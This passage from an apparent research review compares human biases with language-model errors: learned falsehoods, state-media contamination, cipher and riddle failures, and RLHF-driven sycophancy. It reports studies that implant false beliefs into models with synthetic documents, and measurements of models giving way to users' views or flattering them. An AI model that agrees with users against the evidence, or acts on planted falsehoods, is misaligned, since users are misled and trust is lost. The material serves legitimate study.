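Those results are out of date. Lin and colleagues have since released a version with two answers to choose from, and Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) report in *Judging by the Cover* that current models come close to the human score on it. However, a high score no longer means much. Namjoo and colleagues built a simple classifier that used six features of an answer, such as its length and how many negative words it contained. Without using the question, it distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones 68.9 per cent of the time. Counting negatives helps because correct answers to questions about myths often deny something. When the researchers removed the pairs in which these features most strongly indicated the correct answer, 476 of the 790 remained, and on these the classifier did barely better than chance.

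Models may also have seen the test during training, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites evidence that they have. A false answer also does not prove a false belief, because a model could represent the truth and say something else. *A benchmark for measuring honesty in AI systems* therefore measures honesty separately from accuracy.

### Scattered and consistent errors

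A model might favour the truth even if its training text is half wrong. People who remember a date correctly all give the same date, while those who misremember it give many different ones. Correct answers in a subject like arithmetic also follow rules that a model can learn, but it would have to memorise random mistakes one at a time.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on mathematical text that contradicted itself. The main corpora each contained 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one corpus and followed a single false rule for each type of problem in another.

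The usual way to measure a preference for truth is to check whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. This is misleading when errors can take many forms. Suppose a model has learned only that half of all solutions are wrong, and there are 12 possible wrong answers. It gives the correct answer 50 per cent and each wrong answer about 4 per cent, so the correct answer wins every comparison although the model doesn't favour the truth at all. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct answer with all the possible wrong answers together:

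share = probability of the correct answer ÷ (probability of the correct answer + total probability of the possible wrong answers)

A model that only matches the frequencies in its training text scores 50 per cent. The largest of the first set of models, with 86 million connections, scored 59.0 per cent when the errors were random. The usual comparison would have made the preference look far stronger, because the correct answer beat the wrong one in 87.4 per cent of pairs. When the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8 per cent, so the model showed no preference for the truth. Smaller models, with 3.5 to 26 million connections, showed no such preference on this corpus with either kind of error, though the measure is unreliable for the smallest.

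Krestnikov repeated the experiment with more modern and much larger models. In an additional corpus, the errors varied, but a digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so the model could learn to predict it. The table gives the correct answer's share:

| Connections in the model | Random errors | One false rule | Errors a model can predict from a digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
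| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

The middle column is the most important because it shows that models of every size learned a consistent falsehood about as well as the truth. The last column seems to show models favouring falsehood, though they could also have been less sure of the correct answer. In a model of similar size, the correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer that the digit pointed to.

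The difference affects what models write. When the models with 86 million connections solved problems, those trained with random errors got 52.8 per cent right, and those trained with a false rule got 35.5 per cent. Some of this advantage may arise because random errors spread the remaining probability across different wrong answers, which leaves the correct answer as the most likely one.

Models' preference for a consistent error also rises quickly as the error becomes more common. They preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when the false rule supplied 60 per cent of the solutions instead of half, and in 90 per cent of pairs when it supplied 80 per cent.

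In an earlier version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the preference for truth to compression, arguing that a model favours whichever set of answers takes less information to store. Krestnikov has since withdrawn that explanation. If it were right, models should have favoured the truth more when the false rule required them to store more numbers, but raising the count from 1 to 64 did not increase the correct answer's share. The deciding factor seems to be whether the model can predict the error. One simple false rule was an exception. It corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, and it lost ground to the truth.

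Mathematical exercises are an unusual kind of text, so Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs. Half the training text was genuine, and in the other half every "France" was replaced with "Japan" and every "Paris" with "Tokyo". The models again showed no preference for the genuine version.

This matches part of what Stanovich says about contaminated mindware in people. A belief such as astrology has fixed rules, and different books assign the same sign to the same birthday, so a model can learn it as easily as a true system. A misremembered date lacks that consistency. But Krestnikov's false rules included nothing to discourage people from checking them. The experiments explain how a model learns a consistent falsehood, but they don't establish whether it is unusually hard to remove.

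### When a government supplies the consistency

Where a government controls the media, its version of events may have little competition, whereas most false claims on the web compete with corrections. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) searched CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training models, for text that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found overlapping passages in 3.1 million documents, which was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the copies.

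The researchers tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, extra pretraining on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted news articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted state news on similar topics and random Chinese web pages had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the one trained on scripted news answered no and cited the "people's democracy".

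Commercial models also answered questions about China's institutions and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English, so the same model can give conflicting accounts in different languages. However, a favourable answer isn't necessarily false, and the researchers couldn't retrain commercial models to test them in the same way.

The problem may be worse in languages with less text online. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) reports that state media makes up as much as 17.8 per cent of all web data in some of these languages, with the highest share in Uyghur. Some developers try to remove such material before pretraining. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes filters for Russian state propaganda, which its developers consider necessary because Russian law suppresses the alternatives. Without such filters, a model would treat agreement enforced by law as if people had reached it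 freely.

AI-written articles may also keep false claims in circulation. In *When Generated Information Returns*, Liu (2026) had four models write successive articles from conflicting sources. When the sources included the models' earlier articles, the final articles were 7.3 percentage points more likely to contain the complete false claim but 8.3 points less likely to endorse it. Liu did not train any models on the articles. However, an article that reports a false claim without endorsing it still exposes later readers and models to the whole claim.

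### From false facts to decisions

Models easily learn to repeat false statements, but it is harder to make them act on those statements. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight open models on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each country they targeted. They trained matched models on the same text with the true capitals. The models trained on falsehoods gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 95.8 to 100 per cent of the time.

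They also used the models' knowledge in a game. A simple program is given eight cities and has to find, say, the capital of France. It sends the model seven yes-or-no questions, each about whether the capital is one of four named cities, and picks the city that best fits the answers. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training.

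The program can correct for one wrong answer, which hides small effects. But even on single questions that distinguished the false capital from the true one, the smallest model favoured the false capital only 42 per cent of the time, compared with 27 to 29 per cent for models with truthful training. Much of the gap was therefore present before the program chose a city. The questions don't resemble the training sentences, and the model seems to have learned the wording of those sentences better than the fact they stated.

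False training also caused errors other than the false capital. One model, Gemma-2-9B, found the right capital in 61.7 per cent of games, compared with 88.1 per cent without the false training, and fewer than half of the additional errors were the false capital. If some of a model's answers fit Paris and others fit Berlin, the program may choose a city that did not appear in training. An investigator who looked only for "Berlin" would miss these errors.

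Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair a model. Further training that left out the false statements did not remove them. After training on the true statements, the model again favoured the true capital in at least 96.4 per cent of comparisons, but in the game it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among eight cities. A model that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4 per cent after the same training.

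This is less like the continued influence of misinformation in people than it seems. People may go on reasoning from a claim after accepting that it is false, and their later conclusions lean towards it, but the corrected model chose the false capital in only 25 of 825 games. Its answers to the yes-or-no questions had become almost random, so retraining had apparently damaged its ability to use the facts instead of leaving the false belief in place. The result also comes from only one model, in whose training data false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers added the false statements alongside the true ones, which is closer to what happens on the web, the corrected model was right in 82.7 per cent of games.

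A real case gives a better parallel with human memory. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook users posted that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained models on the posts and asked them for summaries and briefings about the fires. Fifteen of 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on unrelated text. Only seven of the 15 gave the number 183.

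The models had kept the story but not the number, as people often remember the gist of a report and forget the details. In a follow-up, models trained on passages that gave the correct count of 24 but spoke of "arrests for arson" repeated the false story in 58 per cent of answers. They never repeated it after training on passages with the wrong count and the correct legal wording. The experiments were small, and the number of false answers varied from two to eight out of 12 between training runs, but they suggest that checking a model's figures is a poor way to find out what it has learned.

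A model can recognise a falsehood and still act on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) put false notices, such as requests for payment, in five models' prompts and asked the models to rate how credible the notices were. The models then carried out the harmful request in 27 to 99 per cent of the cases they had rated untrustworthy. The user had asked them to act, so some of this may be obedience rather than gullibility.

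### How models respond to challenge

Training on varied, detailed text implants a false claim more firmly in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a model to write 40,000 documents set in a world where a false claim was true. For the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, the documents could include news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model, on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

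The model also used the claim in tasks that didn't mention it, such as writing software for an oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Telling the model that it had just learned something false, and should reason from first principles, did little to correct it. When another model argued against the claim over four turns, the trained model usually kept to it and often tried to persuade the other model. A model that had only read the claim in its prompt often gave it up.

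In a separate experiment on Qwen3-32B, longer reasoning had almost no effect on whether the model kept the false claim. The researchers varied the reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens, beyond which the model mostly repeated itself. It rarely reversed a conclusion it had reached early in its reasoning. We should expect this if the fault lies in the model's knowledge rather than in too little reasoning.

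Claims that conflicted with basic science were less firmly established. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A person might also apply a formula without noticing that it contradicts what they know, but the example makes it hard to say simply that the model does or doesn't believe the law.

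The model defended the false claim about cakes because it was trained on a lot of consistent text supporting it. This resistance looks like one of the defining features of contaminated mindware, but the claim doesn't threaten people who doubt it or flatter people who accept it. Training on consistent text would presumably make the model defend a true claim too, and we would not want it to give up the correct baking temperature because someone argued with it for four turns.

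### Biases of judgment

A bias such as anchoring is harder to trace than a false fact, because no single sentence in the training text states it. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) asked whether such biases come from pretraining or from the example instructions and answers that developers use in post-training.

The researchers took two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two sets of instruction data, one mainly of conversations and the other of language tasks. They trained each model on each set three times with different random settings, producing 12 models. They then measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to two versions of a question. To measure anchoring, for example, they asked what percentage of a budget a manager should allocate, with or without first asking whether it should be more than 74 per cent. A positive score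 meant the answers shifted in the direction of the human bias.

The models' bias scores depended more on the pretrained model than on the instruction data, which suggests that the instruction data wasn't the main cause of the biases. On average, the scores of two models that shared a pretrained model were about 11 per cent closer to each other than the scores of two that didn't. Sharing instruction data made them about 4 per cent closer. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on the same two instruction sets.

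The direction of this result is convincing, but the effect is modest, and post-training did more than the paper's title suggests. One score measures how far a model accepts valid arguments because their conclusions are believable. Before post-training, it was close to zero in both models. Afterwards it was 0.50 for T5 and −0.32 for OLMo, so T5 had acquired the human bias and OLMo its opposite. The pretrained model seems to influence which biases post-training brings out, but not to contain them all fully formed.

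The experiment also doesn't show that the models copied human biases from human text. OLMo and T5 differ in design, size and training text, and any of these differences could have affected the scores. The models had between 7 and 11 billion connections and received fairly light post-training, with no reinforcement learning. The newest leading models go through much more post-training, so the relative influence of pretraining and post-training on their biases may be different.

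Evidence on social stereotypes links a bias more directly to the training text. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined more than 780 versions of models saved at different points in training. In a model with a billion connections, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7 per cent of pretraining and then changed little, even through reinforcement learning. The preference was also stronger for stereotypes whose words appeared together more often in the training text.

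Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining text, which comes close to directly testing what happens when a model is trained without the error. Cleaner text did not consistently reduce bias. Leaving out Reddit reduced gender stereotypes on both tests, but made racial stereotypes weaker on one and stronger on the other. All 25 models had broadly similar biases, probably because stereotypes appear in nearly every kind of writing.

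Later training can still add habits. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, asked models to make arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and found that they often gave the same answer every time. The researchers then put the question in 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. In Olmo-3-7B, preferences that stayed the same despite the change of wording rose from 9.8 per cent of the questions after pretraining to 12.6 per cent after all the later stages, while preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0 to 38.9 per cent. The preferences that stayed the same were also harder to remove. Always choosing the monarch butterfly is hardly irrational, but the result suggests that researchers who test only one wording may attribute a habit to pretraining when it came from later training,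 or the reverse.

### Beliefs without a community

People hold on to false beliefs partly out of fear and loyalty, but a language model has no family or friends to lose. Its developer can also retrain it without its agreement. In the bushfire experiment, models trained on corrected posts hardly ever produced the arson story, whereas a corrected article seldom persuades people to leave a movement they have joined.

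But the pressures that protect a belief in people also affect what they write. If believers are afraid to criticise a doctrine, or a government punishes those who do, the web will contain plenty of text in favour of it and little against. A model trained on that text learns from a one-sided record, even though it does not share the fear. It may hold the belief firmly for the same reason that Slocum's model held on to its baking temperature.

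So a model can contain the content of a contaminated belief, and resist correction, without holding the belief as a person does. Its resistance seems to depend on how much consistent text supports the claim and how little contradicts it, regardless of the claim's content. Post-training works well for correcting false answers that developers know about and can list. It is less reliable for correcting stereotypes and other biases spread throughout the training text, or conclusions that a model has built on a falsehood.

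This judgment could be wrong, because none of these experiments compared a belief people find hard to give up, such as a myth about vaccines, with a dull mistake that was equally common and consistent in the training text.

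## Whether AI errors follow what was common in training

A model can also make errors when all its training text is true, because some tasks and answers appear there far more often than others. This would resemble evolutionary mismatch, because pretraining fits a model to predict internet text, but most people use it for other things.

### Common tasks and common answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares the way training shapes a language model to the way evolution shaped the human body. People get back pain partly because they walk on two legs with bodies whose basic design evolved for walking on four. McCoy and colleagues argue that a system trained on autoregression, which means predicting each word from the words before it, will do better on common tasks than rare ones, and better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text. They expect the likelihood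 of the input to have a weaker effect. They expect frequency to matter even for tasks that have nothing to do with probability.

They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several such tasks, including shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" Three shifts are common online: 1, which is the simplest, 3, which Julius Caesar used, and 13, which people use on forums to hide spoilers. The table gives GPT-4's accuracy on four pairs of tasks:

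| Common task | Accuracy | Rare task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 1 | 82% | Decode a shift of 2 | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort them in reverse order | 32% |

A person who can undo a shift of 1 or 3 can also undo a shift of 2, but GPT-4 scored below 3 per cent on every shift except the three common ones (1, 3 and 13). Frequency also fits its results on sorting numbers, which it did equally well in ascending and descending order. Web pages mention those two orders about equally often, whereas they mention alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse. But frequency doesn't explain everything, because GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13,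 which is by far the most common online.

GPT-4 was also more accurate when the answer was a likely sentence. When each letter had been shifted 13 places in the alphabet, it decoded 51 per cent of ordinary sentences, but only 13 per cent of sentences made of unlikely words in a jumbled order.

### A strong prior and weak evidence

Bayes' theorem explains why common answers have an advantage. For a given piece of coded text, the chance of each possible answer is proportional to:

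chance that this answer would produce the coded text × how common the answer is

Only one sentence fits the code, so a perfect decoder could ignore how common that sentence is. But a model that decodes imperfectly will assign some probability to several sentences and favour the more common ones.

In one test, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 changed the name to "Annabeth". Suppose that "Annabeth" is 50 times as common in text, and that the model's uncertain reading of the letters favours "Annathon" by 10 to 1. The odds are then 50 to 10 in favour of "Annabeth", an 83 per cent chance, so the model gives the wrong name. If it read the letters well enough to favour "Annathon" by 1,000 to 1, the chance of "Annabeth" would fall to about 5 per cent, so the same prior does little harm when the evidence is strong. McCoy and colleagues claim only that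 a model should behave as if it calculated these quantities, not that it actually does.

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) measured a prior more directly by removing the evidence. They gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which alphabet shift had produced them. Every shift was equally plausible, but all three models favoured some over others. One strongly preferred a single shift, perhaps because Caesar's cipher is well known. But the three models had noticeably different preferences, which counts against the idea that such preferences simply reflect how common each shift is online.

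### Ciphers in later models

Reasoning before answering reduces the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of the original tasks. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", o1 was again better at alphabetical order than reverse alphabetical order. Its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely.

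Models without built-in reasoning improved more slowly. *Embers of Autoregression* found that GPT-4 decoded almost nothing with a shift of 12. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), its successor GPT-4o managed a shift of 12 at most 36 per cent of the time. Clearer instructions can improve results without retraining. The method for writing them in *Strategy-Induct* (2026) helped most on the uncommon shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do at the end of the alphabet.

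Some of the original failures have disappeared. GPT-4 once counted 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 when there were 29, a number that appears less often in text than 30. In 2026, Halimeh and colleagues found that two Claude models were right every time on a similar counting task, even with reasoning switched off.

### Famous puzzles with a changed detail

Altered puzzles are the clearest case, because the familiar answer is now wrong and the new question is often easier. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which removes the trick. They gave 30 riddles and their altered versions to nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave six questions each to 100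 people:

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

In 90.8 per cent of their wrong answers to altered riddles, models invented a trick that wasn't needed. People mostly made the opposite mistake of taking real riddles too literally, so the models can't simply have copied this error from people. Memory seems to be part of the cause. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely to solve the altered version.

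The test was somewhat hard on the models. Many altered riddles still included the question "How is this possible?" about something ordinary, which suggests a trick. People saw the same hint, though, and mostly ignored it. The models also had reasoning switched off and had to explain each answer in one sentence. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91 per cent of all the questions right.

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, included reasoning models and also tested whether familiar wording caused the errors. One of their puzzles has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3 and every meeting keeps the remainders different. If there are 15 purple chameleons instead,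 the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon. The researchers then gave the easy version a new setting, with football fans who change teams when they meet. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on 64 sets of problems like this:

| Model | Original puzzle | Easy version | Easy version in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
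| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

The new setting helped all nine models tested. It should not have helped if their only problem were the logic, so this is good evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors. But for the three models in the table, the new setting removed only between a fifth and just over a quarter of the errors on the easy version. The remaining errors may have come from ordinary difficulty, or from new settings that still resembled the original puzzle. Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *PHANTOM RECALL* that prompting models to reason in a structured way improved their performance on altered puzzles, but not to the level they reached on the originals.

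Changing a famous puzzle can also reverse its answer. In the Monty Hall problem, a car is behind one of three doors and sheep are behind the others. You choose a door, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to reveal a sheep. You should switch to the remaining door, which wins the car two times in three. In a version from *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), you want one particular sheep, but the host can't tell the sheep apart and happens to reveal the other one. If your door hides the sheep you want, the host had to reveal the other sheep. If your door hides the car, the host would have revealed that sheep only half the time. Your door is therefore twice as likely as the remaining one to hide the sheep you want, so you should stay. Several models still said to switch. Models were nearly perfect on classic probability puzzles, but their accuracy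 fell by over 20 per cent on average when the puzzles were disguised like this.

Models also make this error when no famous puzzle is involved. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) asked seven models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Six preferred walking, although the car has to be there. In every model, needing the car made driving more likely by roughly the same amount at any distance, but in those six the short distance outweighed this. They treated a requirement as one consideration to weigh against another. The seventh seemed to do the same, but its balance favoured driving.

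Evidence from medical cases is more ambiguous. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, replaced the key symptoms in descriptions of patients so that the correct diagnosis changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro had diagnosed the original case correctly, it gave the same diagnosis for the altered version 60.9 per cent of the time. But most of the remaining symptoms still fitted the old diagnosis, and the researchers had chosen cases in which the two illnesses were almost equally probable to begin with. The model may therefore have weighed the symptoms badly without favouring whichever illness was more common in its training text.

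### Whether it is a bias at all

Someone who believes in ecological rationality could defend the models by arguing that, if 95 per cent of the riddle-like questions in the training text contain a trick, looking for one is a good policy in that environment. Fascendini and colleagues consider this defence and reply that, whatever we call the policy, the models are not checking whether the question needs a trick.

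The reply is persuasive when the wording allows only one answer. A cowboy who arrives on Friday and stays three days leaves on Monday, and expecting a riddle shouldn't change that. The defence is stronger when a question is unclear or the person asking may have made a mistake. Most people who type a slightly wrong version of a famous puzzle may have misremembered it, and so want the famous answer. A helpful model would answer the question as written and mention the original. Researchers could test this explanation by telling a model that the wording is deliberate. If the model still invents a trick, allowing for the user's faulty memory doesn't explain the error.

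So relying on what is common can be sensible on average in training and still be a bias in use, because people who design tests or have unusual problems don't ask questions in the proportions found on the internet.

### Where the comparison with evolution fails

Evolution takes many generations to change an inherited habit, but a developer can train a new model within months. On Malek and colleagues' full set of 97 puzzles, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 62 percentage points lower on the easy versions than on the originals. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, released about a year later, the difference was 31 points.

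Developers can add what is missing from their training data, whereas nobody chose the conditions in which our ancestors lived. They could include rare ciphers, or pairs of riddles with and without the trick. Fascendini and colleagues propose training of this kind but leave open whether it would help with anything besides riddles. In people, short training in one rule of probability didn't help with another. Developers also can only add conditions they have thought of. They can, however, let a model run code, which decodes a cipher with a shift of 2 as easily as one with a shift of 3.

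Explanations based on mismatch are also easier to test in AI than in people. We can't observe the environment humans evolved in, but McCoy and colleagues could count how often each cipher appeared in a large collection of web pages. Researchers can go further and train two models on text that differs only in how common a task is.

When a model gives a riddle's original answer to an altered version, its mistake seems closer to human errors that come from learning than to those that come from evolution. People who have practised a method may keep using it where it no longer fits, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect.

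### Problems that no text had solved

In 2026, AI systems proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. No training text contained those proofs, which refutes the strongest form of the mismatch view, that models can only reproduce what they have seen. The proofs are consistent with the weaker claim McCoy and colleagues made, that rare tasks are harder for a model than equally complex common ones, because a model can solve a problem even if its rarity makes it harder.

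A model working on a proof can use many tokens, and a proof checker will reject a step that only looks right. Together these give the model strong enough evidence to overcome a preference for familiar answers. When a model is asked a riddle, it usually gives one quick answer that nothing checks.

Using familiar patterns can also be part of reasoning. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) suggests that newer models solve puzzles about who knows what by reducing them to familiar structures. Mathematicians do this too, and it works as long as the new problem has the same structure as the old one. Stronger models may be better at telling when it does. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) changed the text of competition maths problems in 14 ways and found that leading models coped well, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 55 per cent.

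Researchers could test how much frequency still matters by giving the newest models common and rare tasks of equal complexity at several effort settings. The models might need more reasoning for the rare tasks but answer them about as accurately. This happened when o1 formed acronyms from the first or second letters of words. It was right 100 per cent of the time with first letters and 99.9 per cent with second letters, but it used far more tokens on the second letters.

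## Whether training rewards bend AI reasoning towards particular conclusions

Motivated reasoning requires a stake in the conclusion, and a language model has no evident standing in a group and little reputation to carry from one conversation to the next. Even its preference for its own work over better work by people could come from familiarity with its own style instead of pride. But training does favour some conclusions over others. It may reward a conclusion that pleases the user, passes an automatic check, or lets the model continue a task it would otherwise have to abandon.

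Training rewards differ from a human stake in their timing. Someone who fears that a conclusion will lose them friends still faces that loss while thinking about the evidence. A model usually receives no reward while it answers a user, because the rewards came earlier, in training, when they changed its connections. If a model has a stake in a conclusion, it is a habit that training once rewarded.

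### How a reward for approval produces agreement

Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training on people's preferences can increase it. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

The process starts with raters, who compare pairs of answers and choose the better one. Suppose a user believes something false, one answer agrees and the other corrects the mistake. Raters choose the agreeing answer 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it seems kinder or because some of them share the mistake. Developers then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict such choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual method, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one answer to the other:

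score for agreeing − score for correcting = ln(.6 ÷ .4) ≈ 0.41

Finally, developers train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, this gives:

new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(β × difference in score)

Here β measures how strongly the training favours high scores. If the model originally agreed with the false belief 20 per cent of the time, a β of 1 raises this to 27 per cent, and a β of 5 raises it to 65 per cent. A mild preference among raters can therefore produce a model that agrees most of the time. Knowing that the belief is false gives a model some protection, since a model that originally agreed only once in 1,000 times would still agree less than 1 per cent of the time with a β of 5.

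The example assumes that all agreeing answers are equally appealing. In practice, raters may strongly dislike a few of them, and that dislike can outweigh their slight preference for the rest.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. On those questions, choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement, and the effect grew with the number of responses to choose from. On the other questions, the same procedure reduced agreement. This is good evidence that rewards can push responses towards agreement, although corrections scored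 higher on most questions. The leading companies' own reward models may differ.

### How much current models agree

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured agreement in eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model read 240 short moral stories and said whether the action in each was wrong or acceptable. The user then replied with one line, and the model answered again. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so the researchers subtracted the rate of change in identical conversations without the user's line. The table gives the remaining increase, in percentage points, for four of the models:

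| Model | User states the opposite view | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Claude Opus 5 did not move, and its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, also seems to flatter little. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60 in Anthropic's own audit of excessive praise, agreement and apology, compared with 1.77 for Opus 5, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst).

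The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, so a single sycophancy score can mislead. For example, a mild challenge moved Claude Haiku 4.5 more than any other model in Huang and Zhang's comparison, but in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), it was the least sycophantic of 13 models. It mirrored the user's opinion in 5.3 per cent of cases when the user asked directly and 7.9 per cent when the user argued for a side. The median rates were 50.0 and 78.9 per cent.

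Changing an answer can be reasonable. Moral stories often have no agreed answer, and another person's opinion is a reason to think again, especially for someone undecided. Claude Sonnet 5 moved by 91.7 points on the ten stories where it had been most undecided. Its movement of 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same verdict all 21 times is harder to defend. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where a change can be right or wrong. Under pressure, one model redid the calculation and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without showing any work.

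A model's tendency to agree with users can also affect which evidence it presents. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested many models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on people's decisions. Every model gave more considerations for the user's initial leaning than against it. This resembles the one-sided search for reasons that Kunda described in people. However, users may often lean towards the better-supported option. A fairer test would give a model the same decision twice, with the user leaning in opposite directions.

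Models also adjust their political answers to the user. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the user's stated ideology predicted shifts in the answers of Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna better than any other attribute. A user's opinion on one topic can also affect answers on another. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored answers about gun control from 0 (free access to guns) to 10 (strict control). Grok's answers averaged 3.08 for users who had presented themselves as strongly against abortion, and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. No other system in the audit linked the two topics.

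*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models shifted their answers towards conservative users. Telling a model that the user was a conservative Republican moved its answers about 13 times as far as saying that the user was a progressive Democrat, and the models that had leaned furthest left moved the most. If models had political loyalties of their own, we would expect them to resist users from the other side. The paper's explanation is that models already assume that whoever asks such questions is on the left, so only the conservative label gives them a reason to change.

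### Models with an assigned identity

A developer or user can also tell a model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models given partisan identities disagreed more about which political messages to endorse, particularly when the messages used persuasion techniques. This looks like partisanship, although endorsing a message is not the same as misjudging evidence.

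Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, used questions with right answers. They gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B the identities of invented Americans, who differed in age, occupation and interests. When a model had answered a question correctly by itself, it then heard from two other characters, one similar to its own and one different, who argued for different wrong answers. The researchers measured:

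in-group bias = share of trials in which the model adopted the similar character's wrong answer − share in which it adopted the different character's wrong answer

The models favoured the similar character, and the bias grew as the contrast between the two characters increased. They also accepted the same wrong answer more often when it came from the similar character. When the researchers hid the characters' descriptions, the bias fell close to zero. In another version, one character gave the right answer, but GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 largely ignored it if it came from the dissimilar character.

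The models may only have been imitating loyalty, without preferring either side. Their training text contains many examples of people trusting their own kind, and a prompt that describes a character can lead them to write what that character would say.

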